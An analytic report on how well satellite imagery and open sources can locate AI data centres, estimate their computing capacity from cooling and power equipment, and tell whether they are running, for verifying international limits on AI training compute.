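Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The figure is the capacity of the sites in the database divided by an estimate of all the AI chips companies have bought. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, coverage was about 15% in November 2025, from 13 American sites, and had reached 44% by September 2026, from 86 sites.

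This estimate is a poor guide to what a state intelligence service could find, because Epoch AI has a small team that buys commercial images and chooses which sites to cover. It gives priority to large sites and leaves out most of those that began operating before 2024. Much of the missing 54% is therefore capacity that nobody tried to hide but that Epoch AI has not catalogued. A state service would have more analysts, its own satellites, and information from spies and intercepted messages, so it would probably find more. Ownership records also suggest that Epoch AI's site database understates what can be found. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an earlier estimate in which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them, when its site database covered only 15% of the total.

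The estimate also overstates what analysts can find from images alone. Epoch AI had news reports, permits and company statements, and its coverage is best in the United States, which publishes the most of these. American builders normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may list the number of buildings, the address and the owner. A verifier could not count on such documents. It would want to know what share of sites analysts find using only images of a country, which the 46% figure does not measure. Researchers could measure this share, at least for sites that nobody had hidden, by giving analysts images of a region whose data centres the researchers already know, withholding the list, and counting how many the analysts find.

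The wide interval matters to a government that wants assurance about undeclared sites. If true coverage were 79%, 21% of a rival's computing would remain unlocated, compared with 70% if coverage were 30%, and the government would draw quite different conclusions in the two cases. To know the true fraction, it would need a good count of the rival's chips, which satellites cannot supply.

### The detection floor for ordinary sites

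Epoch AI says its method misses or handles badly several kinds of site, including the standard Amazon data centre, which has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Analysts can still recognise it by its design, as they did in Mississippi, but this works only for companies whose buildings they have seen before. Epoch AI expects designs like Amazon's to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

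Smaller data centres are more likely to be missed. Epoch AI warns that many sites under 100 MW are too obscure to appear in news or databases, and that together they could provide a significant amount of computing. The Federation of American Scientists limits its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones may be inside existing office, commercial or industrial buildings, or in cities, without the usual equipment outside. Data centres in existing buildings also don't require the land clearing that analysts rely on for early warning.

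These are limits on what open-source analysts notice in practice. An analyst who examines the right image can recognise much smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put this floor at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100e, and they explain it by the equipment that engineers use at each size:

- At 10,000 H100e, a site needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 MW and look out of place beside a small building.
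- At 1,000 H100e, air-cooled chillers are enough, and hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices have the same ones.
- At 100 H100e, the whole cluster fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units, a type found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

The direct evidence for the detection floor is thin. It comes from a test of Joshua Clymer's open-source program, which classifies images as showing a data centre or not. The program found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to show where detection begins to fail, and none was between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The argument from cooling equipment does not depend on the program, and it supports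 a floor in the same range. Even a very sharp image probably could not identify a cluster whose only outdoor equipment is air conditioning like a supermarket's.

The amount of computing that fits under a 10 MW detection floor depends on the chips. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known site, at 1,246 MW for its computers and about 1.5 million H100e, so 10 MW at the same efficiency would provide nearly 12,000 H100e. At Horinger, with Huawei's less efficient chips, it would provide about 5,000. Both figures are several hundred times the 16 H100e above which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require a cluster to be declared. If the practical floor for a search without leads is nearer 100 MW, a site with roughly 100,000 H100e could escape notice, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about twelve days.

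All of this concerns ordinary surface buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they consider the upper end difficult to hide.

### Automated search

Software could examine far more images than people can, which would reduce the need for leads. The Federation of American Scientists describes automated detection of data centres as still mostly conceptual, because a program would need many example images and would struggle to distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings. Clymer's program shows that a basic version is possible, but it is unclear how well it would work across a whole country, where nearly everything it examined would be something other than a data centre.

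A program that examined the 64 million American buildings on the public map and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would produce about 6,400 false alarms. By comparison, Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW in the entire world, which the people who made it thought was probably too low. Ignoring small buildings and those far from a heavy power line would shorten the list a great deal, and newer image models will make fewer mistakes. Many of the remaining flags would correctly identify lawful data centres, which the verifier would have to compare with the declared list. Baker and colleagues suggest combining images with inspections of suspect sites, but inspections go beyond remote sensing.

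A state could also try to evade the search by misleading the software. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) discusses such threats to AI analysis of satellite images. In experiments, researchers have made image programs misclassify objects by adding patterns that a person would barely notice or would find merely odd. They have also tampered with training images so that a program fails on chosen targets. The same tricks would probably not fool a human analyst, but if software decides which images people see, an analyst may never see the relevant ones. A verifier could make a single trick less likely to work by running several independently trained programs and comparing radar images with optical ones. It could also have people check a random sample of the images that the software rejected, which would expose a program that fails often but would almost never find one hidden site among millions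 of buildings.

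## Estimating a site's computing capacity from its cooling and power equipment

Nearly all the electricity that chips draw has to leave the building as heat, so an analyst can use a data centre's cooling equipment to estimate how much power its computers could draw, and then estimate the number of chips from that power. Epoch AI publishes its formulas for doing this. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

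### From cooling units to megawatts

The analyst first identifies the type of cooling and counts the units and their fans. Epoch AI fitted formulas to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products. These formulas estimate how much heat one unit can remove from features such as the number and width of its fans and the floor space it takes up. Chillers and cooling towers need separate formulas. The next step is:

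IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. Epoch AI estimates the whole site's power needs by multiplying IT power by the peak "power usage effectiveness", the ratio of total power to IT power at full load. It assumes a ratio of 1.2 for the largest operators, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others unless it has better evidence. The cooling overhead lies between 1 and this ratio.

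Epoch AI's worked example is one building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. A satellite image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The formula gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. According to a permit document, the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, a flow of 3 gallons a minute counts as one cooling-tower ton, or 4,396 watts of heat, which gives 144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW. The two figures differ by less than 1%.

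This is a good test of the first step only, because the formula and the permit both give the heat the towers could remove under standard conditions. With a cooling overhead of at most 1.2, 210 MW of cooling would imply at least 175 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each of the site's three buildings at 79 MW. Some of the towers are probably spares. At another Google site with seven towers per building, Epoch AI took water vapour from five towers as a sign that a building was close to full capacity. Five towers could still remove 150 MW, so operating conditions probably explain much of the remaining gap. For example, a tower removes less heat than its rating if it has to return cooler water than the rating assumes.

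Permits for Google's site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, suggest more than twice as many cooling towers per building as in Omaha, although power per building seems to be about the same, according to Epoch AI's *Google Cedar Rapids*. An analyst with only a tower count could therefore be wrong about a site's megawatts by a factor of two or more. Epoch AI also uses regulatory filings for these sites, which a verifier might not have.

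### How large the errors are

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be as much as double or as little as half of what Epoch AI's model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly exact. In others, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of a different reference figure, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned it on the same reference data after finding larger errors.

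Epoch AI's more cautious assessment is that estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For a site with a true IT power of 100 MW, 80% of estimates would fall between 71 and 140 MW. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about 90% of estimates would fall within a factor of 1.5 and 99% within a factor of 2.

Estimates of Colossus 2's computing capacity can be checked against its owner's figures. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* counted 119 air-cooled chillers there in August 2025 and put their capacity at roughly 200 MW, enough for about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers in a September image and also estimated 200 MW. SpaceX, which owns the site, later disclosed in a stock-market filing that the first group of chips numbered about 110,000 and had about 210 MW of "compute power".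 Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* treats this as the power of the servers alone and estimates IT power at 239 MW, which would make the chiller-based estimates about 16% too low. The test was not fully blind, because Elon Musk had already posted about the site. By June 2026, the cooling equipment suggested about 850 MW of IT power, compared with 946 MW from the filing.

Estimates this rough can still refute a large exaggeration. Satellite images showed about 350 MW of cooling capacity at Colossus 2 when its owner was claiming 1 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

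The results were less precise at the original Colossus site. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's estimates there ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. In September 2025 the site's operator was also replacing chillers with large cooling towers, and by February 2026 only the towers remained. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* shows the estimate falling from 340 to 268 MW during the changeover and then returning to 340. The 340 MW figure relies heavily on statements about the chips. Musk gave a breakdown by type, and Anthropic, which rents the whole site, said the site has more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips.

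Epoch AI made its largest known error at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin. Its analysts mistook rows of big fans for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which they recognised as unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the fans belonged to air-cooled condensers, which blow air over closed pipes without evaporating water, so each fan removes far less heat than one on a cooling tower. The mistake is understandable because the fans are so large. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* reports 172 of them, each 20 feet (6.1 metres) across, slightly wider than those in Omaha. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the first building at 369 MW, about a quarter of the original estimate.

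Published projections for Fairwater were also too high. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (November 2025) projected 3.3 GW from four buildings by late 2027, with a warning that the figures were more speculative than usual. The current projection is 2.3 GW of IT power from eleven buildings in 2028. Some of the change is due to a new building plan, but the projected power per building has fallen by more than half.

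### Checks from other equipment

An estimate based on other equipment can reveal a mistake in one based on cooling. At the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI estimated total power from six sources, including company reports, cooling equipment and chip numbers. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

Substations are useful because they limit how much power a site can draw from the grid. At Colossus, the local utility had published the capacity of a planned substation as 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists found a third substation of about the same size in a satellite image and inferred that it would also supply about 150 MW. This was about right, since the utility had announced a further 150 MW for the site. But the inference depended on the utility's published figure for a neighbouring substation. Sites with their own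 gas turbines can also use more power than the grid supplies.

The combined capacity of a site's backup generators often matches its peak power, but analysts usually need permit documents to learn the capacity of each generator. Epoch AI also finds that backup capacity at the largest AI sites is increasingly much lower than peak power. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that an analyst could also estimate the number of rows of racks from satellite images of a building's foundations taken before the roof goes on.

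Floor area may also help in estimating capacity, especially where the cooling equipment is not visible. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* found that power capacity is highly correlated with square footage. A model trained on sites of known capacity, with inputs including floor area and climate, filled in the missing figures. This method may work well for ordinary data centres, but it is risky for AI sites, whose racks draw far more power in the same space. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes nearly identical three-storey buildings in all three zones of the campus, including the zone without cooling for AI. A model based on floor area would give all these buildings roughly the same power capacity.

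### From megawatts to chips

When analysts know the type of chip, they can convert IT power into a number of chips:

Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the other parts of a server, such as memory and ordinary processors. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. For chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74, so a chip rated at 1 kilowatt would need 1.74 kilowatts of IT power. The final step converts chips into H100e:

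H100e = chip quantity × FLOP per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

The divisor is the H100's peak speed at 8-bit precision, the number format that Epoch AI believes most leading training runs use. This is twice the 16-bit speed, so a cap stated in FLOP per second has to specify a precision. For example, 10^20 FLOP per second is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit and about 50,000 at 8-bit.

Satellite images don't show which type of chip a site uses. Epoch AI usually infers it from the site's owner and opening date, using separate estimates of which companies bought which chips and assuming that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. For example, it assumes Nvidia's B200 for a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025, and a mix of two generations of Google's own chips for a Google site opening in early 2026.

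Many steps in the estimate for Horinger relied on information from other sources. Cottier and Bye estimated from cooling equipment that the four buildings meant for AI could support 286 MW of IT power. Only three were running. Epoch AI multiplied the buildings' capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding development zone, which gave 170 MW for the three. Huawei's sales suggested that the chips were about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B. Based on company disclosures, a 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 H100e, so the 910Cs provide about 80,000 H100e and the whole site about 81,000. If the racks in those three buildings were full, the total would be about 107,000 H100e, but the buildings would look the same from above.

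The estimate for Horinger, about 480 H100e per megawatt, is consistent with Huawei's published system specifications. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Ascend AI chip ecosystem scales*, a system of 384 Ascend chips draws about 559 kilowatts. At 0.76 H100e per chip, and allowing 14% for other equipment, that comes to about 460 H100e per megawatt.

Google's Omaha site has about 199,000 H100e on 237 MW, or about 840 per megawatt, 1.8 times as many as Horinger. American sites also differ from one another. Google's site in Lincoln, Nebraska, has almost the same computing capacity as Omaha on 141 MW because its chips are newer, according to Epoch AI's *Google Lincoln*. Another Google site has three buildings and 237 MW, like Omaha, and images of the two sites would show nearly the same equipment. Yet Epoch AI estimates this site's capacity at only 101,000 H100e. Its buildings opened between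 2023 and 2024, while Omaha's third opened in 2026.

The difference will grow as chips improve. Omaha's first building, which opened in 2024, has an estimated 40,000 H100e. Epoch AI projects about 401,000 for the fifth, due in 2028, with the same 79 MW of IT power.

Recent corrections to Epoch AI's database show how uncertain assumptions about a site's chips can be. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* recorded a cut in the estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while its power hardly changed (199 to 197 MW). Analysts had assumed that the site used only the Ascend 910C. They now think it has a mix of Huawei chips and 83,600 of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. In an October revision, they listed Meta as the probable owner of the chips at a planned site in Cedar Rapids and cut the site's projected capacity from 3.7 million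 to 2.3 million H100e.

Human sources have prompted corrections too. In April 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the final capacity of Meta's Prometheus from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e after an expert familiar with the project said that some of the buildings were not for AI.

### From H100e to FLOP per day

Most of the proposed caps apply to the total FLOP of a training run, so a verifier also needs to know how quickly a site could reach the threshold. Chips in a large run spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another, and they reach only a fraction of their peak speed. Assuming 35% utilisation:

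FLOP per day = H100e × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 86,400 ≈ H100e × 6 × 10^19

The 35% is an assumption that satellites cannot check. Scher and colleagues assumed 50% when setting their 16-chip threshold. At 35%, training takes 1.4 times as long, so 100,000 H100e would need about 17 days instead of 12 to reach 10^26 FLOP. The table applies the formula to Epoch AI's estimates, assuming each site uses all its chips for a single run.

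| Site | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW | FLOP per day | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 480 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 21 days |
| Google Omaha | 237 | 199,000 | 840 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 8 days |
| Google Lincoln | 141 | 198,000 | 1,400 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 8 days |
| Colossus 1 | 340 | 276,000 | 810 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6 days |
| Fairwater, first building | 369 | 446,000 | 1,210 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 4 days |
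| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 | 8.8 × 10^25 | 27 hours |

Colossus 2 gets about 2.5 times as much computing from a megawatt as Horinger. This is close to the ratio in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), which found that Nvidia's GB200 system delivers 2.6 times as many FLOP per watt as Huawei's.

A convenient round figure for converting megawatts to FLOP is 1,000 H100e per megawatt, the ratio that Koopmanschap and Barten use. At that ratio, one megawatt provides about 6 × 10^22 FLOP a day, though the true figure for the sites in the table ranges from about 3 × 10^22 to 8 × 10^22. A 10 MW site would need about 40 hours to reach 10^24 FLOP and 167 days to reach 10^26. With chips as efficient as those Epoch AI projects for Omaha's fifth building, it would reach 10^26 in about 33 days.

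### The total error and the margin that a cap would need

Cottier and Bye give a 90% interval for Horinger of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, so the estimate is good to roughly a factor of two in either direction. The error in IT power alone is a factor of about 1.5 at the same level of confidence. If the other errors, mainly in the type of chip and the share of racks in use, are independent of this one, together they contribute a factor of about 1.7. A second, equally good estimate of IT power from an independent source such as a substation would therefore reduce the total error only from a factor of 2.0 to about 1.8.

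Even this interval assumes that analysts have correctly identified who made the chips. If Horinger's 170 MW powered chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the site would have about 200,000 H100e, well above the top of the interval. American export controls make that unlikely for a Huawei campus, but a state hiding a violation would have good reason to install its best chips at a site where outsiders expected inferior ones.

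A cap on capacity needs a wide margin to allow for errors like these. Suppose an agreement limits each site to 100,000 H100e. A site exactly at the limit would have about a 5% chance of appearing to exceed 200,000, so a verifier who wanted few false accusations might act only on estimates above that. The verifier would then have a 95% chance of flagging a site only if its true capacity were at least about 400,000 H100e.

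If Epoch AI's figures were the true capacities, the verifier would flag Fairwater's first building about 97% of the time, Colossus 1 nearly 80%, and Omaha, at twice the limit, only about half. More images would not correct a wrong assumption about chips or cooling. Negotiators could allow a margin for error by setting the cap at a quarter of the level they fear.

The cap could also be set in megawatts of IT power, which would remove the uncertainty about chips but allow more computing with each new generation of them. By the same reasoning, a verifier could then reliably detect violations at about 2.4 times the limit instead of four times. A limit on cooling equipment would be even easier to check, since analysts could count towers and fans. But it would be a poor measure of computing, because Google would use more than twice as much of its allowance at Cedar Rapids as at Omaha for about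 the same power.

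## Telling whether a site is running

Heat is the most direct sign that a site is running. An analyst needs signs of activity to verify a shutdown or determine when a new site starts operating, because the number of cooling towers is the same whether the chips inside are busy, idle or switched off.

### Where the heat goes

A computer does almost no mechanical work, so when a data centre runs steadily, heat has to leave as fast as electricity arrives:

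electricity used = heat carried off in warm air + heat carried off in water vapour + heat radiated by surfaces

A site with a total load of 100 MW sheds 100 MW of heat. Air-cooled chillers and dry coolers (large radiators with fans) put most of it into the air. Removing all 100 MW this way would take about 10 tonnes of air a second, warmed by 10°C. Cooling towers evaporate water instead. Each litre carries off about 2.4 megajoules, so if evaporation removed all the heat, the site would lose about 42 litres of water a second, or 3.6 million litres a day.

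A satellite detects only the last term in the equation. Cooling equipment that covers 10,000 square metres radiates about 0.6 MW more at 37°C than at 27°C, less than 1% of the site's heat. The rest leaves in air and vapour that are mostly transparent at the wavelengths thermal cameras use. *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) makes the same point about city heat maps, which show the radiative temperature of the surfaces in view. An analyst has to infer a site's heat output from the temperatures in a thermal image.

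Inferring from surface temperature whether a site is running depends heavily on the type of cooling. On a day at 35°C with 25% humidity, evaporation can cool water towards 21°C, so the exhaust of a working cooling tower may be cooler than the air around it, and much cooler than a sunlit car park. At a site of equal power with dry coolers, the cooling equipment would be hotter than the air. An analyst who ranked the two sites by surface temperature would wrongly conclude that the dry-cooled site was using more power.

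Weather also affects thermal readings from a single site. *A Closed-Loop Thermal Dynamic Model for AI Data Center Cooling Load Simulation* (2026) includes both computing heat and outdoor conditions as influences on the thermal behaviour of AI data centres that mix air and liquid cooling. The same surface temperature can therefore indicate different computing loads in January and July.

Heat is better evidence that a site has power than that its chips are doing work, because chips that are on but idle still give off a lot of heat. *Dynamic Stability Assessment of Grid-Connected Data Centers Powered by Small Modular Reactors* (2026) assumes that computers in a very large data centre draw half their peak power when idle, though the share is probably lower for AI chips.

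### Public thermal sensors

Thermal satellites differ greatly in spatial resolution. The table shows how many of each satellite's pixels would cover a 10,000-square-metre cooling yard.

| Sensor | Pixel width | Pixels on the yard | When it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODIS (NASA) | 500 m in reprocessed maps | 0.04 | Daily |
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | 1 | Every 8 days together, mid-morning |
| ECOSTRESS (space station) | 70 m | 2 | Irregularly, at varying hours |
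| HotSat-2 (SatVu) | 3.5 m | 800 | To order, near noon or midnight |

If a 10 MW site had 1,000 square metres of cooling equipment 10°C warmer than its surroundings, a Landsat pixel containing all of it would read about 1°C warmer. *HeatMat* (2026), a simulation of city temperatures, puts Landsat's accuracy at about 3°C. Comparing a site with its neighbours in the same image removes some of that error, because they share the same atmosphere, but it does not correct for differences in roofing. Landsat 8 also passes at about 10:12 a.m., according to HAQAST (2026), a NASA applied-science team, and by then the sun has been heating dark roofs for hours.

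A University of Wisconsin–Madison poster from HAQAST (2025) used Landsat 8 images from the first half of 2022 to show that one Atlanta data centre was visibly warmer than the buildings around it. One warm building is weak evidence that a site is running, since a dark roof could look just as warm with nothing running underneath.

Two larger studies disagree. *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' et al., 2026) used MODIS maps from 2004 to 2024 to study thousands of data centres outside dense cities. It found that the land surface warmed by 2.07°C on average after a site began operating, and that the effect reached up to 10 kilometres away. If server heat caused this warming, thermal satellites could date the start of operations almost anywhere. But the study compared each place with its own past, so it could not separate server heat from the effect of replacing fields with buildings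 and tarmac.

The paper reports 1°C of warming out to 4.5 kilometres, which would also take an implausible amount of heat. Surfaces within that circle would have to radiate nearly 400 MW more than before, and the wind would carry away still more. Hardly any data centre built in those years drew that much power.

The opposing study, which Jiawei Jing of the Makuhari Development Corporation led, followed 12 data centres near Tokyo through 13 years of thermal images and compared them with control sites. Harper (2026), in *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres*, summarises the results:

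- By day, the ground became 1.8 to 2.2°C cooler once a data centre opened, because its roof reflected more sunlight than the fields it replaced.
- At night, the change directly over the buildings was negligible, and clusters several kilometres wide warmed by less than 0.3°C.
- In drier climates, warming at night began during construction, before any servers arrived, as it does at warehouses.

The Tokyo study is the more convincing one because it used control sites and a heat calculation. According to the calculation, warming on the scale of the earlier claims would need 6 to 43 times more heat than the facilities could release. The Uptime Institute, which advises the data-centre industry, also considers waste heat a minimal contributor to local warming at present. A verifier therefore probably cannot tell from coarse thermal images whether an ordinary data centre has started or stopped. The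 study did not test a gigawatt-scale AI campus, and because it used averages, it does not show whether a sharper camera could pick out hot equipment.

### Sharper thermal images and vendors' claims

HotSat-2, SatVu's replacement for the satellite it lost in 2023, went into orbit on 30 March 2026. The World Meteorological Organization's satellite database entry, *HOTSAT-2*, lists it as operational in an orbit that crosses the equator at local noon, and therefore also at midnight. Its camera can produce 3.5-metre pixels partly because it uses mid-wave infrared, at wavelengths of a few micrometres instead of about ten. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) explain in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that measuring true temperature requires paired channels, which only much coarser sensors have. HotSat-2 is therefore better at showing which parts of a site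 are warmer than others than at measuring their temperatures. The midnight pass should be more useful than the noon one because reflected sunlight contaminates mid-wave images by day.

SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) tells investors that the company's thermal images can date the moment a site goes live, follow its load as it grows, and check an operator's capacity claims against its heat, all "regardless of weather". The weather claim is wrong for any thermal camera in orbit, because cloud blocks the radiation. *Urban Heat MiniCubes* (2026), a data set for research on city heat, notes that cloudy pixels record a temperature below that of the real surface. Thin cloud that a filter misses could therefore make a running site look cold, and an inspector could wrongly conclude that it had shut down.

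The main published example is SatVu's thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025) says the image distinguishes active sections from dormant ones across chillers, transformers and electrical yards. It gives no metered load to confirm this, and *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that the company did not name the facility. The image is probably from 2023, because SatVu had no working satellite when it released the picture in December 2025.

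Two images from different dates are better evidence than one. SatVu's *Hot or Not* compares two views of a new gas-liquefaction unit at Golden Pass, an American export terminal. On 3 May 2026 the unit gave off no discernible heat, and on 9 July its coolers were active and its exhausts hot. The comparison shows that a thermal camera with 3.5-metre resolution can tell whether a heavy industrial plant is running. Data centres are harder to judge, because turbine exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than the air, while chiller exhaust is perhaps ten or twenty degrees hotter.

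Thermal cameras on drones have produced more evidence on data centres themselves. SynMax, a company that sells energy data to traders, has published several flights:

- SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50 MW building with cooling units installed across its roof, all uniformly cold. The company concluded that the building was not yet running, although it had a reported start date of October 2025.
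- SynMax's *Beyond the Visual* found a 52 MW unit in Red Oak, Texas, running on 21 January 2026, when an industry database still listed it as under construction.
- At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in August 2026, SynMax saw warmth in some sections of a cooling array and read this as partial or growing load. Microsoft had announced in June that its first facility there was fully operational.

The drone flights suggest that checking whether equipment is warm or cold works at close range, and that it can give more current information than an industry database. None of the flights comes with a meter reading, so they are much weaker evidence about partial load. At Fairwater, spare capacity or mild weather could also have left some sections cool. SynMax sometimes claims too much. Its *Vulcan Weekly Research* calls warm cooling equipment at Stargate Abilene "definitive evidence" of AI workloads on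 a particular Nvidia chip. Heat can show that the equipment is running, but not which chip is in use or what job it is doing.

A verifier monitoring a rival state would probably have only satellites. SynMax's *Muskogee's First Data Hall Is Already Live* says that satellite images cannot show whether a facility is drawing power, while SatVu says they can. Each company's view suits what it sells. An independent test would not be difficult. A cooperating operator could supply hourly meter readings while a satellite took images at several loads, in different seasons and with different types of cooling. NASA (2026) describes a similar check for its own sensors, in which ground instruments at sites such as Lake Tahoe measure the surface as the satellite passes.

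Frequent infrared images could show whether a site's temperature stays steady through the day, which Scher and Thiergart suggest as a sign of a working data centre. They rate infrared detection of working data centres as highly feasible. Most commercial buildings, by contrast, vary substantially over a day, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The method needs several high-resolution images every 24 hours. Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer* reports that SatVu plans ten satellites and up to 20 images a day, but its third HotSat was still awaiting launch in May 2026. Each image also covers only 16 square kilometres, so the satellites are much better suited to checking known sites than to searching a country.

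### Fans, plumes, exhaust, lights and cars

Ordinary optical images can show that cooling equipment is working. Many satellites record red, green and blue light a fraction of a second apart. Fan blades move between these exposures, so a spinning fan shows coloured streaks, while a still one looks grey. In an image of Horinger from 18 August 2026, Epoch AI found streaks on some of the cooling-tower fans at Building 5. Because the structure was also complete, Epoch AI judged the building operational. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* calls the evidence of operation strong for two buildings at Eagle Mountain, where many fans had streaks and cars stood at the entrances.

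The streaks are weak evidence of how much computing a site is doing. The power a fan uses rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so an operator at half load saves electricity by running all the fans slowly. Running all the fans at half speed takes about an eighth of full fan power, while running half of them at full speed takes half. A site at half load may therefore have all its fans spinning, while a site at full load may need only a few on a cold day. Engineers also run fans during tests before any chips arrive.

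Analysts sometimes call a site operational without seeing any activity. According to notes quoted by 404 Media, Epoch AI concluded that 110,000 chips were running at an early stage of Colossus 2 because the gas turbines looked connected, little construction remained around them and Elon Musk had posted about the site. The conclusion may well be right, but this evidence shows only that the site was ready to run. It would not help detect a shutdown, because the site would still look finished after the chips were turned off.

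If a site makes its own electricity, turbine exhaust is a much clearer sign that it is running. The exhaust is hot enough to stand out in a thermal image, and counting the active turbines gives a rough idea of the load. Night lights are much less useful, because a data centre has few windows and keeps its security lights on. NASA's Black Marble maps, which the HAQAST poster describes, showed Houston going dark in the February 2021 power cuts, but their pixels are 500 metres wide.

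| Sign | Off or running? | Part load or full? | What spoils it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm dry coolers or chillers, 3.5 m thermal | Fairly good at night | Weak | Cloud, sun, season, spare units |
| Warm cooling towers, 3.5 m thermal | Uncertain | Weak | Evaporation, dry weather |
| Site temperature, 70 to 100 m thermal | Poor for ordinary sites | None | Roof colour, a neighbouring plant |
| Streaks on fans | Good if many fans spin | Weak | Tests, cold weather, wind turning idle blades |
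| Vapour plumes | Good when visible | Some, if each tower is distinct | Warm or dry air, which hides them |
| Turbine exhaust | Good for the turbines | Moderate | Grid supply, or power sold to others |
| Night lights | Poor | None | Security lighting, large pixels |
| Parked cars | Weak | None | Builders and maintenance crews |

Several of these signs fail under the same conditions. Cold weather slows fans and cools chillers, while clouds hide the fans from optical cameras and the heat from thermal cameras. Agreement between the signs is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were fully independent.

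### A site reported as shut down

If a state reports that it has closed a data centre, one clear image of hot turbine exhaust, or of fans spinning across a whole building, is enough reason to demand an explanation. A thermal image that shows little heat is much weaker evidence that the site has closed, because the site may be running at low load, evaporating water may be keeping its cooling towers cool on a dry day, or thin cloud may have crossed the view.

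A site that stops drawing grid power may still be running on backup power. On 22 July 2026, a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia led a cluster of data centres to switch to backup power within about thirty seconds, which removed roughly 3 GW of demand from the grid without a shutdown, according to *Identifiability-Guided Composite Load Modeling of AI Data Centers* (2026). Albustami, Taha and colleagues (2026) show in *Data Center Load Reductions* that even data from a recorder at the site's grid connection may not be enough to distinguish a switch to backup supply from a fall in computing. Satellites could help by detecting the heat of running generators.

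A series of images showing a cold site is limited evidence that the site stayed off, because it could have run between them. Suppose a satellite sharp enough to detect a site's heat passes every eight days and clouds spoil half of its images. If a site of 100,000 H100e secretly restarted for the 17 days it needs to reach 10^26 FLOP, there would be about a 77% chance that at least one clear image showed it running. For a site of 10,000 H100e that restarted for the 40 hours it needs to reach 10^24 FLOP, the chance would be about 10%. Daily images would greatly raise these chances, although cloudy seasons would still leave gaps.

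Low load is a bigger problem at the largest sites. A tenth of Colossus 2's chips would equal nearly 150,000 H100e, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about eleven days. The site would give off perhaps a tenth of its usual heat, which an analyst might attribute to ventilation and maintenance. Knowing that a site is mostly off is therefore weak assurance for a gigawatt campus, though for a 20 MW site it would mean very little computing remained.

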